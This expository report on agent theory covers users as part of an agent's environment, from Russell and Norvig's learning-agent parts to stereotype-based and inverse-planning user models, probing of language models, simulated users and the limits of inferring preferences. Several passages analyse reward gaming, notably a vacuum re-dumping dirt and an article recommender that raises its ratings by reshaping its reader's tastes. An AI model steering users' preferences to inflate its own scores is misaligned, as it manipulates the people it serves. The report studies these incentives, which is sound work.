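# Learning agents whose environment includes their users: user modelling in agent theory

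## What is a learning agent, and where does the definition leave its user?

A learning agent is a system that chooses actions based on what it perceives and uses experience to improve its choices. Improvement is judged by a performance standard, which is a criterion set outside the agent for telling good behaviour from bad. Everything outside the agent is its environment. A chess program's environment, for example, is the board and the opponent. When the agent serves a person, as a tutoring program or a news feed does, its environment includes that person, the user. The user holds the preferences that the agent should satisfy, and the agent's actions can change the user. User modelling is the attempt to give such an agent a way to predict what its user wants, believes or will do. A user model is whatever part of the agent makes these predictions, whether a programmer wrote it or the agent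 learned it in training without anyone naming it.

The people who developed agent theory mostly worked with examples other than users, such as checkers, vacuum cleaners and the spectra of molecules. Their definitions still apply to an agent with a user, but their rule that the performance standard must be outside the agent's control holds less reliably in that case.

### The parts of a learning agent

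The usual reference is *Intelligent Agents*, a chapter of Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*. An agent, for them, is anything that perceives its environment through sensors and acts on it through actuators. What it perceives at one moment is a percept, and the complete record so far is its percept sequence. An agent function assigns an action to every possible percept sequence. The agent is rational if it always selects the action with the highest expected performance, given the evidence in the sequence and whatever knowledge its designer built in. (Expected, not actual: a pedestrian who crosses an empty street and dies under a cargo door that has dropped off an airliner was not irrational to cross.)

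Rationality in this sense requires learning, since an agent that ignores its percepts cannot correct its designer's mistakes. Russell and Norvig divide a learning agent into four parts. The performance element selects actions, and would be the whole agent if the agent did not learn. The critic assesses the agent's behaviour against the performance standard and sends its assessment to the learning element, which changes the performance element to improve its future choices. The problem generator proposes actions that seem suboptimal given what the agent knows but might teach it something.

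The running example is an automated taxi. After the taxi swerves left across three lanes of traffic, the critic registers the shocking language of the other drivers, and the learning element forms a rule that this was a bad action. The problem generator might suggest trying the brakes on different road surfaces. Much of this learning doesn't require a standard of what is good. The taxi can learn how fast it slows down on a wet road by braking and checking only whether its next prediction comes true. Learning what is worth doing is harder. If passengers leave no tip after a rough ride, the missing tip is a percept like any other until the performance standard marks it as a loss. Similarly, a chess program can perceive that it has checkmated its opponent, but it can't determine that this is good without a performance standard.

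The performance standard therefore has to be fixed, and Russell and Norvig ask readers to think of it as entirely outside the agent, so that the agent cannot adjust it to fit its own behaviour.

They credit the design to *Models of Learning Systems* (1978), an encyclopedia article by Bruce Buchanan, Tom Mitchell, Reid Smith and Richard Johnson, who wanted one vocabulary for adaptive control, pattern recognition and artificial intelligence, which often described the same problem in different words. The article defines a learning system as any system that uses information from one interaction with its environment to do better in later ones. *A Model for Learning Systems* (Smith, Mitchell and colleagues, 1977) had already listed the six components of such a system. The performance element, critic and learning element kept their names in the later textbook. An instance selector picks the training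 examples, which is roughly the problem generator's job. A "blackboard", which the system can rewrite, stores whatever the components need to share. The last component, the "world model", is the framework of the task, which the system cannot change: the rules of the game, the form of the inputs and outputs, the methods, and the standard that the critic applies. The name is misleading today because it suggests a learned picture of the world.

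Buchanan and colleagues noticed that a designer who watches a program learn, criticises it and changes its assumptions is doing what a learning system does, one level up. They therefore described stacks of systems in which each layer can change the world model of the layer below. In their example, Arthur Samuel's checkers program, one layer tuned the weights on features of the board, and the layer above it replaced useless features with new ones. The designer sits above the top layer as final critic, and none of the layers adjusts the designer. A "fixed" framework was thus one that a layer could not change for itself, though the layer above it or the designer could.

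People also appear lower down in the 1978 model. The medical program MYCIN, with its companion TEIRESIAS, left criticism to a human, who judged the results, located the faulty rule and suggested a repair. This makes the person a working part of the system. A poker program of the period had two versions. In one, an expert player, human or programmed, acted as critic. In the other, the program inferred how good its bet had been from the opponent's next action, using predefined axioms and a model of the opponent that belonged to the fixed framework. This second version is close to the subject of this report because it used the behaviour of another player inside the game to evaluate its bets. However, it was not meant to serve that player, and nobody would have worried if it had unsettled them.

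Two decades later, Mitchell (1997), in *Machine Learning*, defined a program as learning if experience E improves its performance at some class of tasks T, as measured by P. For checkers, T is playing the game, P could be the share of games won, and E is the games played so far. *Machine Learning Basics*, a chapter of the deep-learning textbook by Goodfellow and colleagues, quotes Mitchell's definition but does not formally define the three terms because they can vary so widely. David Poole and Alan Mackworth, in *Learning Issues*, give much the same triple as task, data and measure of improvement. A designer can choose games won, floors kept clean or what the user likes as P, and the definition makes no distinction between them.

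### The formal version

Theorists cut time into steps. At step t the agent takes an action aₜ and the environment returns a percept eₜ, which consists of an observation oₜ and a number rₜ, the reward. The history hₜ is everything that came before step t, that is, a₁e₁a₂e₂ … aₜ₋₁eₜ₋₁. Two conditional probabilities then describe the interaction:

- the policy π(aₜ | hₜ), which gives the probability that the agent takes each action after a given history;
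- the environment μ(eₜ | hₜ, aₜ), which gives the probability of each percept after that history and that action.

The value of a policy is the total reward to expect when the two run together for m steps:

V(π, μ) = E[r₁ + r₂ + … + rₘ]

A learning agent does not know its environment, μ, and must learn about it from the history. If the agent has a user, the user is part of μ, along with the weather and the network connection.

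Russell and Norvig define a performance measure over sequences of environment states, so a vacuum-cleaning agent is judged by what actually happens to the floor. In this formalism, the agent is instead judged by a number it receives as part of its percept. The two measures agree in a designed game, but they can differ when the number reaches the agent through something the agent can affect.

AIXI, which Marcus Hutter proposed in 2000, is the idealised limit of this kind of agent. It treats every computer program as a hypothesis about its environment. It discards the programs that contradict its history, gives each remaining program q the weight 2^(−ℓ(q)), where ℓ(q) is the program's length in bits, and takes the first action of the plan with the highest weighted total reward up to the end of its life. The weighting favours shorter programs, which is a form of Occam's razor. No computer can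 run AIXI, but researchers have built approximations, one of which had some success with small games such as a partially observable Pac-Man. Jan Leike and Hutter weakened the case for AIXI's optimality in 2015, when they showed that the notions of optimality used to support it were either subjective or so weak that every policy meets them.

AIXI remains useful for showing which parts of a problem are left when computation is unlimited. It represents a user as the part of some program q that turns the agent's actions into rewards. With enough experience, AIXI might predict that user very well, but it would still have no separate notion of serving anyone. The formalism is also defined so that the agent interacts with the world only through its actions and percepts. Nothing in the world can therefore damage or modify the agent, but the formalism includes no similar protection for the user against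 the agent.

Whole histories are unwieldy, so most results use a smaller model. A Markov decision process (MDP) has a set of states, a set of actions, transition probabilities T(s′ | s, a) for reaching state s′ from state s by action a, and a reward function R(s, a). The Markov assumption is that the probabilities of what comes next depend only on the present state and action, not on earlier ones. The textbook's toy vacuum cleaner world is an MDP with eight states, because the machine is in one of two squares and each square is clean or dirty.

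In an MDP the agent sees the state. In a partially observable MDP (POMDP) it sees only an observation o, which occurs with probability O(o | s′, a), and it must carry a belief b that assigns a probability to every state. After each step it revises the belief:

b′(s′) ∝ O(o | s′, a) · Σₛ T(s′ | s, a) b(s)

The sum on the right predicts where the state has moved. The factor in front of it gives more weight to candidate states that make the observation likely.

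The horizon is the number of future steps whose reward the agent takes into account. An agent with a horizon of one step is myopic and picks whichever action has the highest immediate reward. Many authors use a discount instead, so that a reward k steps ahead is multiplied by γᵏ, with γ below 1. This works like a soft horizon of about 1/(1 − γ) steps, or a hundred steps when γ is 0.99.

Regret measures how well a learner did given that it had to learn. It is the reward that the learner lost by comparison with the best fixed policy chosen in hindsight:

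Regret(n) = (reward of the best fixed policy over n steps) − (reward the learner earned over n steps)

If a learner collects 45 points when the best single policy would have collected 60, its regret is 15. Some regret is unavoidable, because the learner has to try things. Theorists look for learners whose regret grows more slowly than the number of steps, n, because the average regret per step then shrinks towards zero.

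### Why the standard sits outside the agent

Russell and Norvig's reason for scoring environment states breaks down when the environment includes a user. They argue that if success meant the agent's opinion of its own performance, an agent could reach perfection by deluding itself. They add that humans are notorious for "sour grapes", such as deciding they never really wanted a Nobel Prize after failing to get one. In the first edition of the chapter, *Intelligent Agents* (1995), they argued that some agents could not answer if asked how happy they were with their work, and others would fool themselves. They therefore insisted on an objective measure "imposed by some authority", with the designers as outside observers.

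An outside measure can still be a bad one. A vacuum cleaner that earns points for dirt collected can collect the dirt, tip it back on the floor and collect it again. Russell and Norvig advise designers to score what they want in the environment, not the behaviour they think will produce it. Awarding a point for each clean square at each step removes the incentive to tip out the dirt. This works because whether a square is clean depends only on its current state, whatever the machine did to it before, and the machine cannot lower the standard of cleanliness by acting on the floor.

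The textbook's example environments have included users from the start. The 1995 edition lists a medical diagnosis system, whose environment is a patient and a hospital and whose goals include a healthy patient. It also lists an English tutor, whose environment is a set of students and whose goal is their test score. The tutor's whole job is to change its users, so altering people does not in itself make an agent bad. The safeguard is that the test stays the same while the students change, so a tutor that has taught them nothing cannot make them pass.

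If the tutor is scored by how much students say they have learned, the score still depends on environment states, as the textbook requires, because the students and their opinions are part of the environment. But the tutor can now raise its score either by teaching more English or by getting students to overrate themselves. The taxi's tips have the same weakness, since a gentle ride earns them but so might a hard-luck story on the screen it uses to talk to passengers. The textbook's rule prevents the agent from grading itself, but not from influencing the user who grades it. An agent that cannot lower its own standard can sometimes get the user to lower theirs, which brings back the problem of sour grapes.

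### A program that recommends one article a day

Both editions of the chapter mention a software robot that scans news sources and shows people the items that interest them. To do well, it must learn each person's interests. In the later edition it also sells advertising, so its standard includes revenue that the user may not care about. The example from here on is a simpler version of that program, with one reader and no advertisers. Each morning it sends the reader one article. By evening it has received the number of minutes the reader spent on the article and the reader's rating of it, from 0 to 10. Its designer wants the highest total of ratings over a year.

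| Term | In the article recommender |
| --- | --- |
| Environment | The reader, the supply of articles, and anything else that affects either |
| State | The articles on offer today, and the reader's tastes, beliefs and mood |
| Action | The article sent today |
| Percept | Minutes spent reading, and the rating |
| Reward | The rating |
| Performance element | The rule that picks an article from the ratings the program predicts |
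| Critic | The routine that reads each rating as good or bad by the standard and reports it |
| Learning element | The procedure that revises the predictions afterwards |
| Problem generator | The routine that now and then tries a topic with few ratings so far |
| Performance standard | The sum of ratings over the year |
| Horizon | The days that remain in the year |
| User model | The predicted ratings, and whatever else in the program anticipates the reader |

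Here the designer and the reader set the standard together, since the designer chose the formula, a plain sum, and the reader supplies every number in it.

Suppose a reader always rates science articles 6. The same reader rates politics articles only 5 at first, but each one received raises the rating of the next by 0.1, up to a maximum of 9. Over n days, science brings in 6n points and politics 5n + 0.05n(n − 1), until the politics rating reaches its maximum. The totals are equal at 21 days, and politics wins over any longer period. Over a full year, politics scores 3,203 and science 2,190. A program with a horizon of one day therefore sends science for ever, while a program that looks a year ahead sends politics every morning, including the first ten days, when the reader likes it less. *Intelligent Agents* includes an exercise in which students show that an agent with a time limit may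 have to act differently in the same state at different times. The recommender is an example, because when politics stands at 5 it should send politics if a year remains but science if only ten days remain.

Nothing in this story involves a lie or a faulty instrument. The reader's nines in December are as sincere as the fives in January. The reader may even be better off, as people often are with an acquired taste. But the program did not send politics because the reader wanted politics. It did so because the reader could be brought to want it, and to rate it highly, within the time available. (When every optimal policy changes the user relative to doing nothing, there is an influence incentive.)

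### What a user changes

A recommender can't sense a user's taste for politics the way a vacuum cleaner senses dirt, so it has to infer that hidden state, which makes its task a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). A rating of 4 might reflect the topic, the writing or a bad night's sleep, and twenty minutes on one page might mean fascination or confusion. The program therefore has to keep a belief about the reader and update it, typically by Bayesian inference. Feedback from a tired reader is unreliable, and Buchanan and colleagues had already warned designers about noisy feedback. A system that treats every criticism as correct learns fast from a reliable critic, but with an unreliable one it can commit itself to errors from which it never recovers.

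The agent's actions also change this hidden state. The reader changes partly because of what the program has sent, so the program has influenced the ratings it receives on day 200. Much of machine learning assumes instead that its target is fixed or changes independently of the learner. Poole and Mackworth, for example, suggest discarding old data when the world is changing. Even an innocent experiment can change the reader. Russell and Norvig explain the problem generator with Galileo, who dropped rocks from a tower to improve his own theory of motion and not "to modify the brains of unfortunate passers-by". A recommender that sends a politics article only to find out whether the reader likes politics still changes the reader's hidden state, by a tenth of a point in the example above.

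Regret becomes hard to define for the same reason. If the program tries politics once, gets a 5 and goes back to science for the rest of the year, its records show sixes for science and a five for politics, so its regret calculated from them is almost zero. A year of politics would have earned about a thousand points more, but those points would have come from a reader whose tastes had changed over that year.

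Last, the source of evaluation is now inside the environment. No move in checkers changes what counts as winning, because the rules are part of the fixed framework. The recommender's formula is also fixed, but the reader determines the rating each article receives. If the standard is the sum of ratings, the program that sends politics all year fully meets the definition of a rational agent. If the standard is what the reader wants, and the ratings are only evidence of that, the program has changed what it was supposed to measure, and the definition does not specify whether it should satisfy what the reader wanted in January or what the reader wants in December.

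A change in a reader's preferences is different from a broken sensor. If someone tapes over a vacuum cleaner's dirt sensor, the floor stays dirty, and any outside observer can confirm it. Likewise, if a program forged its reader's ratings, an observer could still check them against the reader's real opinion. But when a reader who has come to prefer politics gives a 9, the rating is accurate. An observer who wants to call that 9 a mistake has to appeal to what the reader used to prefer, or to some view of what is good for people, and the definition of a learning agent includes neither.

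## How does an agent build a model of its user?

At first, the article recommender has no ratings to learn from, so it must use something else to guess what its reader will like. Elaine Rich's *User Modeling via Stereotypes* (1979) addressed the same problem with Grundy, a program that acted as a librarian and suggested novels. Grundy took a few facts about each person and filled in the rest from stored descriptions of types of people, such as feminists, scientists and sports fans. Later researchers replaced these descriptions with a theory of how people choose. Language models, the programs behind today's chatbots, form guesses about their users that no programmer wrote down.

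### Stereotypes

A stereotype in Grundy was a list of attributes, each with a value, usually from −5 to 5, and a confidence rating from 0 to 1000. The sports-person stereotype, for example, had a value of 5 for taste for thrills, with a rating of 700, and a value of −5 for taste for romance, with a rating of 500. Events called triggers activated a stereotype. A trigger could be a male first name, a word the user chose to describe themselves, or the news that the user never watched television. Every user also got an "any person" stereotype, whose middling values had such low ratings that almost any other evidence replaced them.

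Grundy merged the active stereotypes into a record of the individual. If they gave different values on a scale, it took an average weighted by their ratings. It also stored the reasons for each entry, which made the record easier to repair. In Rich's sample session, a man described himself with words including "Jewish", and Grundy inferred liberal politics and an interest in religion. It suggested a novel about a girl who nearly becomes a nun. When he turned it down, Grundy went through its reasons one by one, starting with the least certain, until he said that he had no interest in the relationship of man to God. Grundy then replaced the inferred interest in religion with his answer.

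The stereotypes themselves could change too. Each time Grundy learned something about a user, it adjusted the stereotypes that had made a prediction on the point:

new value = (c · old value + observed value) / (c + 1)

The constant c sets how slowly a stereotype changes, so that a few unusual users can't change it much. Confirming evidence also raised the rating, by the rating of the new evidence divided by the old rating, and conflicting evidence lowered it by the same amount. Evidence rated 700 would move a rating of 100 by 7 points but a rating of 700 by only 1. Grundy could not determine whether a failed prediction came from the stereotype or from the trigger that had activated it, so it marked down both. During the trial, its "man" stereotype came to predict less taste for suspense and fast plots, because the men who used the program were mostly intellectuals.

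Twenty-three people took part in that trial. They liked the sound of 102 of the 141 books that Grundy chose with its user model (72%), and of 54 of the 114 that it picked at random (47%). This difference probably overstates how much the model improved the choice of books, because Grundy also used the model to decide which features of a book to mention. It described the random books by random features, so some of the gain may have come from better descriptions.

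Another weakness Rich noticed was that Grundy's early guesses counted for more than later ones. Its rules gave them no priority, but they determined which books Grundy suggested and which questions it asked next.

### Working backwards from behaviour

Stereotypes only cover the kinds of people somebody thought to describe. Inverse planning doesn't need a list of types, because it assumes that all people tend to do what they believe will get them what they want. In *Action understanding as inverse planning*, Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009) turned this assumption into a calculation and tested whether people interpret one another's behaviour the same way.

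They treat the person under observation as someone solving a Markov decision process. In their mazes every step costs a little until the walker reaches its goal, so a sensible walker takes the shortest route. For each possible goal, a planning algorithm works out how probable every move would be, with a parameter β for how reliably the walker picks the best one. Bayes' rule then turns the calculation round:

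P(goal | actions, environment) ∝ P(actions | goal, environment) · P(goal | environment)

Suppose a wall with a gap in it stands between the walker and goal B. If the walker goes round the wall, B becomes less likely, since someone heading for B would have used the gap. If the wall has no gap, the same path is not evidence against B.

Sixteen volunteers watched animated dots move through mazes and judged, at various points, which of three goals each dot was heading for. Their judgements correlated 0.97 with a model that allowed the goal to change along the way, and 0.82 with a model that assumed one fixed goal. In a second experiment, sixteen people saw the whole path and then judged what the dot's goal had been earlier. The correlations were 0.95 and 0.57, a wider gap. A simple rule that used only the latest move reached 0.96 in the first experiment and 0.91 in the second, so most paths did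 not need the full model. All these figures measure agreement with human guesses, which can be wrong about a real person.

The fixed-goal model could explain a detour only as noise, because it didn't allow for a change of mind. In the first experiment it therefore fitted best with β at 0.5, while the model with changeable goals fitted best at 2.0. A recommender that assumes fixed tastes would fail in the same way when a user's preferences change, treating a reader's drift from science to politics as erratic clicking.

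Inverse reinforcement learning applies the same idea to whole reward functions. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent receives rewards and learns a policy that earns more of them. The inverse method looks for a reward function that would make somebody's observed behaviour sensible. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell published algorithms for it in 2000. According to *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020), some early versions looked for a reward function under which the demonstrated path scores at least as well as every alternative. Taken strictly, this assumes that the demonstrator makes no mistakes. Bayesian versions can allow for mistakes because they keep a probability for every candidate reward function. The exact calculation is often intractable, and many later systems use only the single reward function that fits best.

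### Choices, corrections and words as evidence

Demonstrations are one kind of evidence about what a person wants. Jeon and colleagues propose treating nearly everything a person does around a robot as a choice from a set of options, even if the person never thought of it as a choice. To use a new kind of evidence, a designer must specify what else the person could have done and what robot behaviour each option corresponds to.

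| What the person does | What the person could have done instead | What the robot can conclude |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Picks one of two routes | Pick the other | The chosen route is probably better |
| Demonstrates a route | Demonstrate any other route | This route is probably among the best |
| Pushes the robot's arm aside | Push it some other way | The altered movement probably beats those that other pushes would have produced |
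| Switches the robot off | Leave it running | Stopping is probably better than carrying on |
| Tells it to avoid the rug | Give some other instruction | Routes that keep off the rug are probably better |

An agent should interpret an instruction in light of what else the person could have said. A robot that never moves has obeyed the instruction "Do not go into the water", but a person who wanted it to stay still would have asked for that. Praise and blame also need careful interpretation. Studies have found that people reward and punish a robot relative to what they expected of it, so if a reader rates an article 4 after a week of excellent ones, the rating may only mean that the article was worse than usual.

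To turn a choice into numbers, Jeon and colleagues use the Boltzmann-rational model, which is common in psychology and economics as well. If r(c) is the reward of the behaviour that option c stands for, the probability that the person chooses c is

P(c | r) = exp(β · r(c)) / Σ exp(β · r(c′))

where the sum runs over all the options c′. The parameter β is the person's assumed rationality. At β = 0 every option is equally likely, whatever it is worth, and as β grows the person picks the best option almost every time. After seeing a choice, the agent updates its belief about the reward function:

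P(r | c) ∝ P(c | r) · P(r)

If several signals are independent given the reward function, the agent can multiply their likelihoods, using a separate β for each kind of signal if needed.

For example, a recommender may not know whether a reader prefers news or essays, so it starts with a probability of 0.5 for each. The preferred kind is worth 1 to the reader and the other kind 0. The recommender offers one article of each kind, and the reader clicks on the news. With β = 2, a reader who prefers news does this with probability e²/(e² + 1), or about 0.88, and a reader who prefers essays does it with probability 0.12. The click therefore raises the odds that the reader prefers news from 1 to e², or about 7.4. A second click on news multiplies the odds by e² again, to about 55, which is a probability of 0.98.

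With β = 0.5, the same click has a probability of 0.62 from a reader who prefers news and 0.38 from one who prefers essays. Each click therefore multiplies the odds that the reader prefers news by only 1.65. After two clicks the odds are 2.7, a probability of 0.73, and the recommender would need eight clicks in a row to reach a probability of 0.98.

| | β = 2 | β = 0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Probability of "prefers news" after one click on news | 0.88 | 0.62 |
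| After two clicks | 0.98 | 0.73 |
| Predicted probability that the third click is also on news | 0.87 | 0.56 |

The reader did the same thing in both columns, so the difference comes entirely from β, the rationality that the designer assumed. If the assumed β is too high, the recommender becomes sure too soon. Among essay lovers whose true β is 0.5, about one in seven will click on news twice in a row, and a recommender that assumes β = 2 will then be 98% sure that such a reader prefers news. The inference also depends on which options the designer assumes the reader had. If the page had shown only news that day, both kinds of reader would have had to click on news or nothing, and in a model with no "nothing" option the click gives no evidence about which kind of reader made it.

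Baker and colleagues also found that values of 2 and 0.5 best fitted their volunteers in the first and second experiments, though on a different scale of costs. One possible reason they give for the drop is that the instructions for the second experiment mentioned scientists who were not sure how the walkers decided where to go. So even people may change how rational they take someone to be because of a line in the instructions. A harder problem is whether behaviour can reveal both a person's rationality and their preferences, since each can be mistaken for the other.

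Jeon and colleagues warn that a robot with a wrong model of the human may infer a worse reward function than a designer would have written by hand. Their method gives the agent a belief about the reward function, which is usually uncertain. Assistance games model the problem of acting well on such a belief. In these games, the human and the agent share a reward function that only the human knows.

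### Wants, beliefs and responses

A user model can describe what the user wants, what the user believes, and how the user will respond to what the agent does. The same click can fit several combinations of these. Suppose a reader clicks on a headline about a rail strike. She may enjoy news about transport, or she may believe, wrongly, that the strike affects her train tomorrow. She'll probably click on the next such headline in either case, so a model of her responses alone predicts her clicks equally well. But in the first case she would like more articles about transport, while in the second she needs to be told that her train is running.

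Baker and colleagues' general scheme for inverse planning treats belief and desire as separate causes of action. The version they tested, however, assumes that the walker can see the whole maze and therefore has only true beliefs. The model must then explain every wrong turn by a different goal or by noise.

In *On the Strengths and Weaknesses of Data for Open-Set Embodied Assistance*, Tambwekar, DeCastro and colleagues (2026) trained an assistant on simulated players of Overcooked, a cooking game. Each player follows one of five sets of priorities, such as always making steak before soup, and most also have one of sixteen defects, such as not noticing that a pot is full or thinking it best to serve only a single dish. The right correction is whatever the same player would do next without the defect, so the assistant learns to fix the mistake and leave the priorities alone. This was possible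 because the programmers wrote priorities and defects as separate code, whereas a real cook who serves a single dish might be mistaken or might prefer it that way.

An agent that plans ahead relies mainly on its model of how the user will respond, which can include how the user's tastes and beliefs will shift. The recommender that sends politics all year needs only to predict that each politics article raises the next rating by a tenth of a point. It could find the best plan for the year without representing what the reader wants.

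### User models inside language models

Grundy's designer could print out its user model and read it. A language model has no such readable record, so researchers look for a user model in the activations of its neural network by probing. They record the activations while the network processes a conversation and train a simple classifier, called a linear probe, to predict some attribute of the user from them. In *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024) did this for age, gender, education and socioeconomic status with LLaMa2Chat-13B, an open model from Meta. They had no suitable set of real chats with labelled users, so they had language models play users of each kind. They then added a sentence such as "I think the age of this user is" to each conversation and recorded the activations at that sentence's last word. The best probes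 were right 94% to 98% of the time on conversations not used in training.

A successful probe shows that the information is present, but the chatbot might not use it. Chen and colleagues therefore shifted the activations toward one group or another and watched the answers change. When they used probes trained for this purpose, GPT-4 could match the altered answers to the intended group for 93% to 100% of the test questions. Some changes were unpleasant. When asked about travel to Hawaii, the chatbot first offered direct and connecting flights, but after the researchers set the user's status to low, it claimed there were no direct flights.

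Nineteen people then used the chatbot with a dashboard that showed its guesses about them. After six turns, the guesses about age, gender and education were right 78% of the time, well below the figure for the role-played chats. Averaged over all turns, accuracy was 70% for men and 59% for women. Most of the nineteen were students or researchers, so these numbers are rough. One man kept getting suggestions of dresses, and the dashboard showed that the chatbot had classified him as female. The probe's reading therefore matched how the chatbot was treating him, even though it was wrong about his gender. A woman found she got better answers after she set her gender to male.

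In *Reading Between the Prompts*, Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2025) point out that a language model role-playing a female user will mostly write what it associates with women, so a probe trained on role-played chats can't separate the user's gender from the stereotype. They instead built 14,000 conversations from templates, and separately controlled whether users stated their demographic group and whether they talked about stereotyped foods, drinks, hobbies or character traits. All three models they tested, which had seven to nine billion parameters, inferred demographic groups from the topics alone. For some groups, the inference persisted even after the user had said otherwise. A user who introduced himself as a man and then asked about clothing design could still be represented as a woman.

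In Grundy, a specific fact about a person displaced a stereotype because Grundy had a rule for this and a list of reasons to check. These language models have no such rule, and six rounds of talk about hobbies can override what the user said at the start. Neplenbroek and colleagues could largely correct this by using the probe to steer the activations back towards the stated identity. But this requires access to the network's internals, and someone has to decide in advance which attributes to watch. The probes in both studies cover demographic categories, which are at best a clue to what a person wants or believes.

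### Language models as stand-ins for users

Developers also use language models directly as user models. To test or train an agent that talks to people, they have a language model play the customer and often grade the conversation afterwards. This is much cheaper than hiring people, but it only helps if the simulated customer behaves like a real one.

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, checked this on τ-bench, a set of customer-service tasks such as changing a flight or returning an order. They recruited 451 people to play the customer in 165 tasks, with the same agent the simulated customers had. They scored 31 language models from 0 to 100 on how closely they resembled the people. The score averages four measures of behaviour, one of how well the agent's success rate matches, and one of how well the ratings match. Groups of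 people compared with one another scored 92.7, and the best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0.

| | People compared with people | DeepSeek-V3.1 compared with people |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Style of communication | 87 | 45 |
| How much information the user gives at a time | 98 | 87 |
| Asking for clarification | 88 | 75 |
| Reaction to the agent's errors | 94 | 88 |
| Ratings after the conversation | 97 | 74 |

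The simulated customers were too polite and too much alike. They tended to supply all their details at the start, seldom seemed unsure, and tried something else when the agent made a mistake, whereas people would push back. They also rated the agent too highly. GPT-5.1's rating of overall quality was too high by 18% of the rating scale. More capable models were not reliably better at playing customers, except within OpenAI's GPT series. Four models that their developers had trained to imitate users or humanlike behaviour scored between 47 and 67, though at least three of them were small. The people used for comparison were paid volunteers acting from written instructions, so a customer who stood to lose real money on a cancelled flight might have differed even more from the simulators.

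*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated users with people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria on τ-bench's shopping tasks. The agent's measured success rate varied by up to 9 percentage points depending on which language model played the customer. Simulated users made the agent look better than it was on moderately difficult tasks and worse on hard ones. This only partly agrees with Zhou and colleagues' finding that simulated users make an agent's work too easy. Simulated users were the poorest substitutes for speakers of African American Vernacular English and Indian English, so an agent tuned on them would be tuned least well for those speakers, and you could not tell this from its test scores.

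The lenient ratings are probably a bigger problem for a learning agent than the polite style, because the agent can use the ratings to judge how well it is doing. If the simulated customer stays pleased after a botched refund, the agent gets no evidence that a real customer would mind.

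## Can a user's preferences be recovered from behaviour?

Behaviour alone does not determine what a user wants, even if the agent knows exactly what the user would do in every situation. Inverse planning and the Boltzmann model address this by adding an assumption about how a user's wants lead to choices. The agent can learn nearly everything it needs if that assumption is right, but a slight error in it may lead the agent to conclude the opposite of the truth, and more data of the same kind won't correct the mistake.

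### Ambiguity with a perfectly rational user

Even a user who never makes a mistake leaves the agent with many candidate reward functions. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), Ng and Russell characterised all the reward functions under which an observed policy is optimal. If rewards depend only on the state, these are the solutions R of

(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹R ≥ 0 for every action a

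P_π contains the transition probabilities when the user follows the policy, and P_a contains those for action a. The term (I − γP_π)⁻¹R is the value of each state under the policy. The condition therefore requires the user's own action to lead, on average, to states at least as valuable as those any other action would lead to.

A constant reward always passes this test, because it makes every state equally valuable. If a reader does not care what she reads, clicking on news every morning is as good as anything else she could do, and therefore optimal. To address this, Ng and Russell preferred reward functions under which the observed policy beats the alternatives by a wide margin.

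Other ambiguities remain, but they do less harm. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proved that two reward functions rank all policies in the same order exactly when some combination of three changes turns one into the other:

- multiplying every reward by the same positive number;
- potential shaping, which adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from state s to state s′, so that the user gets a bonus for entering a state and pays it back on leaving;
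- redistribution, which moves reward between the possible outcomes of an action and keeps the average the same.

Moving value from one possible outcome to another, with the average unchanged, is harmless only while the outcomes keep their probabilities. Suppose a vague headline leads half the time to an article about chess and half the time to one about golf. A reader who values the chess article at 10 and the golf article at 0 will click as often as a reader who values both at 5. If the recommender can later check the topic before it sends an article, the difference between these readers matters, because only the first prefers chess.

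A Boltzmann-rational user's behaviour reveals more about her preferences than a perfectly rational user's, because the frequency of her mistakes shows how strongly she prefers one option to another. If her reward were constant, she would click at random, so consistently clicking on news rules out a constant reward. An agent that knows her whole policy and has the right model of how she chooses will infer a reward function that ranks policies correctly.

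### Separating wants from ways of choosing

In practice the agent has to work out how the user chooses as well as what the user wants. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) describes a person as a pair (p, R). R is the reward function, and the planner p turns a reward function into behaviour and includes all the person's biases and errors. A pair fits the observed policy π if p(R) = π.

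Any reward function can be paired with some planner to produce a user's observed policy π, because one possible planner outputs π whatever reward function it receives. A planner that maximises a reward function R also produces the same behaviour as one that minimises −R.

Suppose the recommender offers one news article and one essay each morning, and the reader always clicks on the news. At least three explanations fit:

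| How the reader chooses | What the articles are worth to her | What the recommender should send |
| --- | --- | --- |
| She picks the best article | News 1, essays 0 | News |
| She picks the worst article | News −1, essays 0 | Essays |
| She clicks on news whatever it is worth | Any values at all | Her clicks give no guidance |

Different preferences can also produce the same behaviour when a reader makes mistakes. In the Boltzmann formula, the probabilities depend only on the product of β and the reward. A reader with β = 2 who values news 1 unit more than essays clicks on news 88% of the time, and so does a reader with β = −2 who values news 1 unit less than essays.

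Armstrong and Mindermann assume the agent already knows the reader's full policy, so watching the reader for another year would not help. They also use an earlier theorem about corrupted rewards to show that the agent cannot guarantee low regret by acting cautiously. Whatever it does, some reward function that fits the evidence makes its regret at least half of the worst possible.

### Why the simplest explanation may be the wrong one

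The obvious objection is that a reader who hates news and always picks the worst article is a silly hypothesis. Scientists deal with silly hypotheses by preferring simple ones, a rule known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a thing, and argue as follows:

1. Take the simplest pair that fits the behaviour. Running its planner on its reward function produces the policy, so a program for the policy need be only slightly longer than a program for the pair.
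2. A few more lines of code turn the policy into a degenerate pair. One such pair has a planner that simply follows the policy and a reward of zero for everything. Another has a planner that grabs the highest immediate reward, and a reward function that pays 1 for whatever the person in fact does and 0 for anything else. Flipping both signs in that pair gives one more.
3. These degenerate pairs are therefore almost as simple as the simplest pair there is.

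Under the zero reward, nothing matters to the user, and under the reward for doing whatever she does, she never makes a mistake. An assistant that believed either would find nothing in her life to improve. A designer could ban these pairs of planner and reward, but similar ones would remain. Armstrong and Mindermann consider requiring the planner and the reward to be about equally complex, but point out that one could get around this by using one degenerate pair in some situations and another in the rest.

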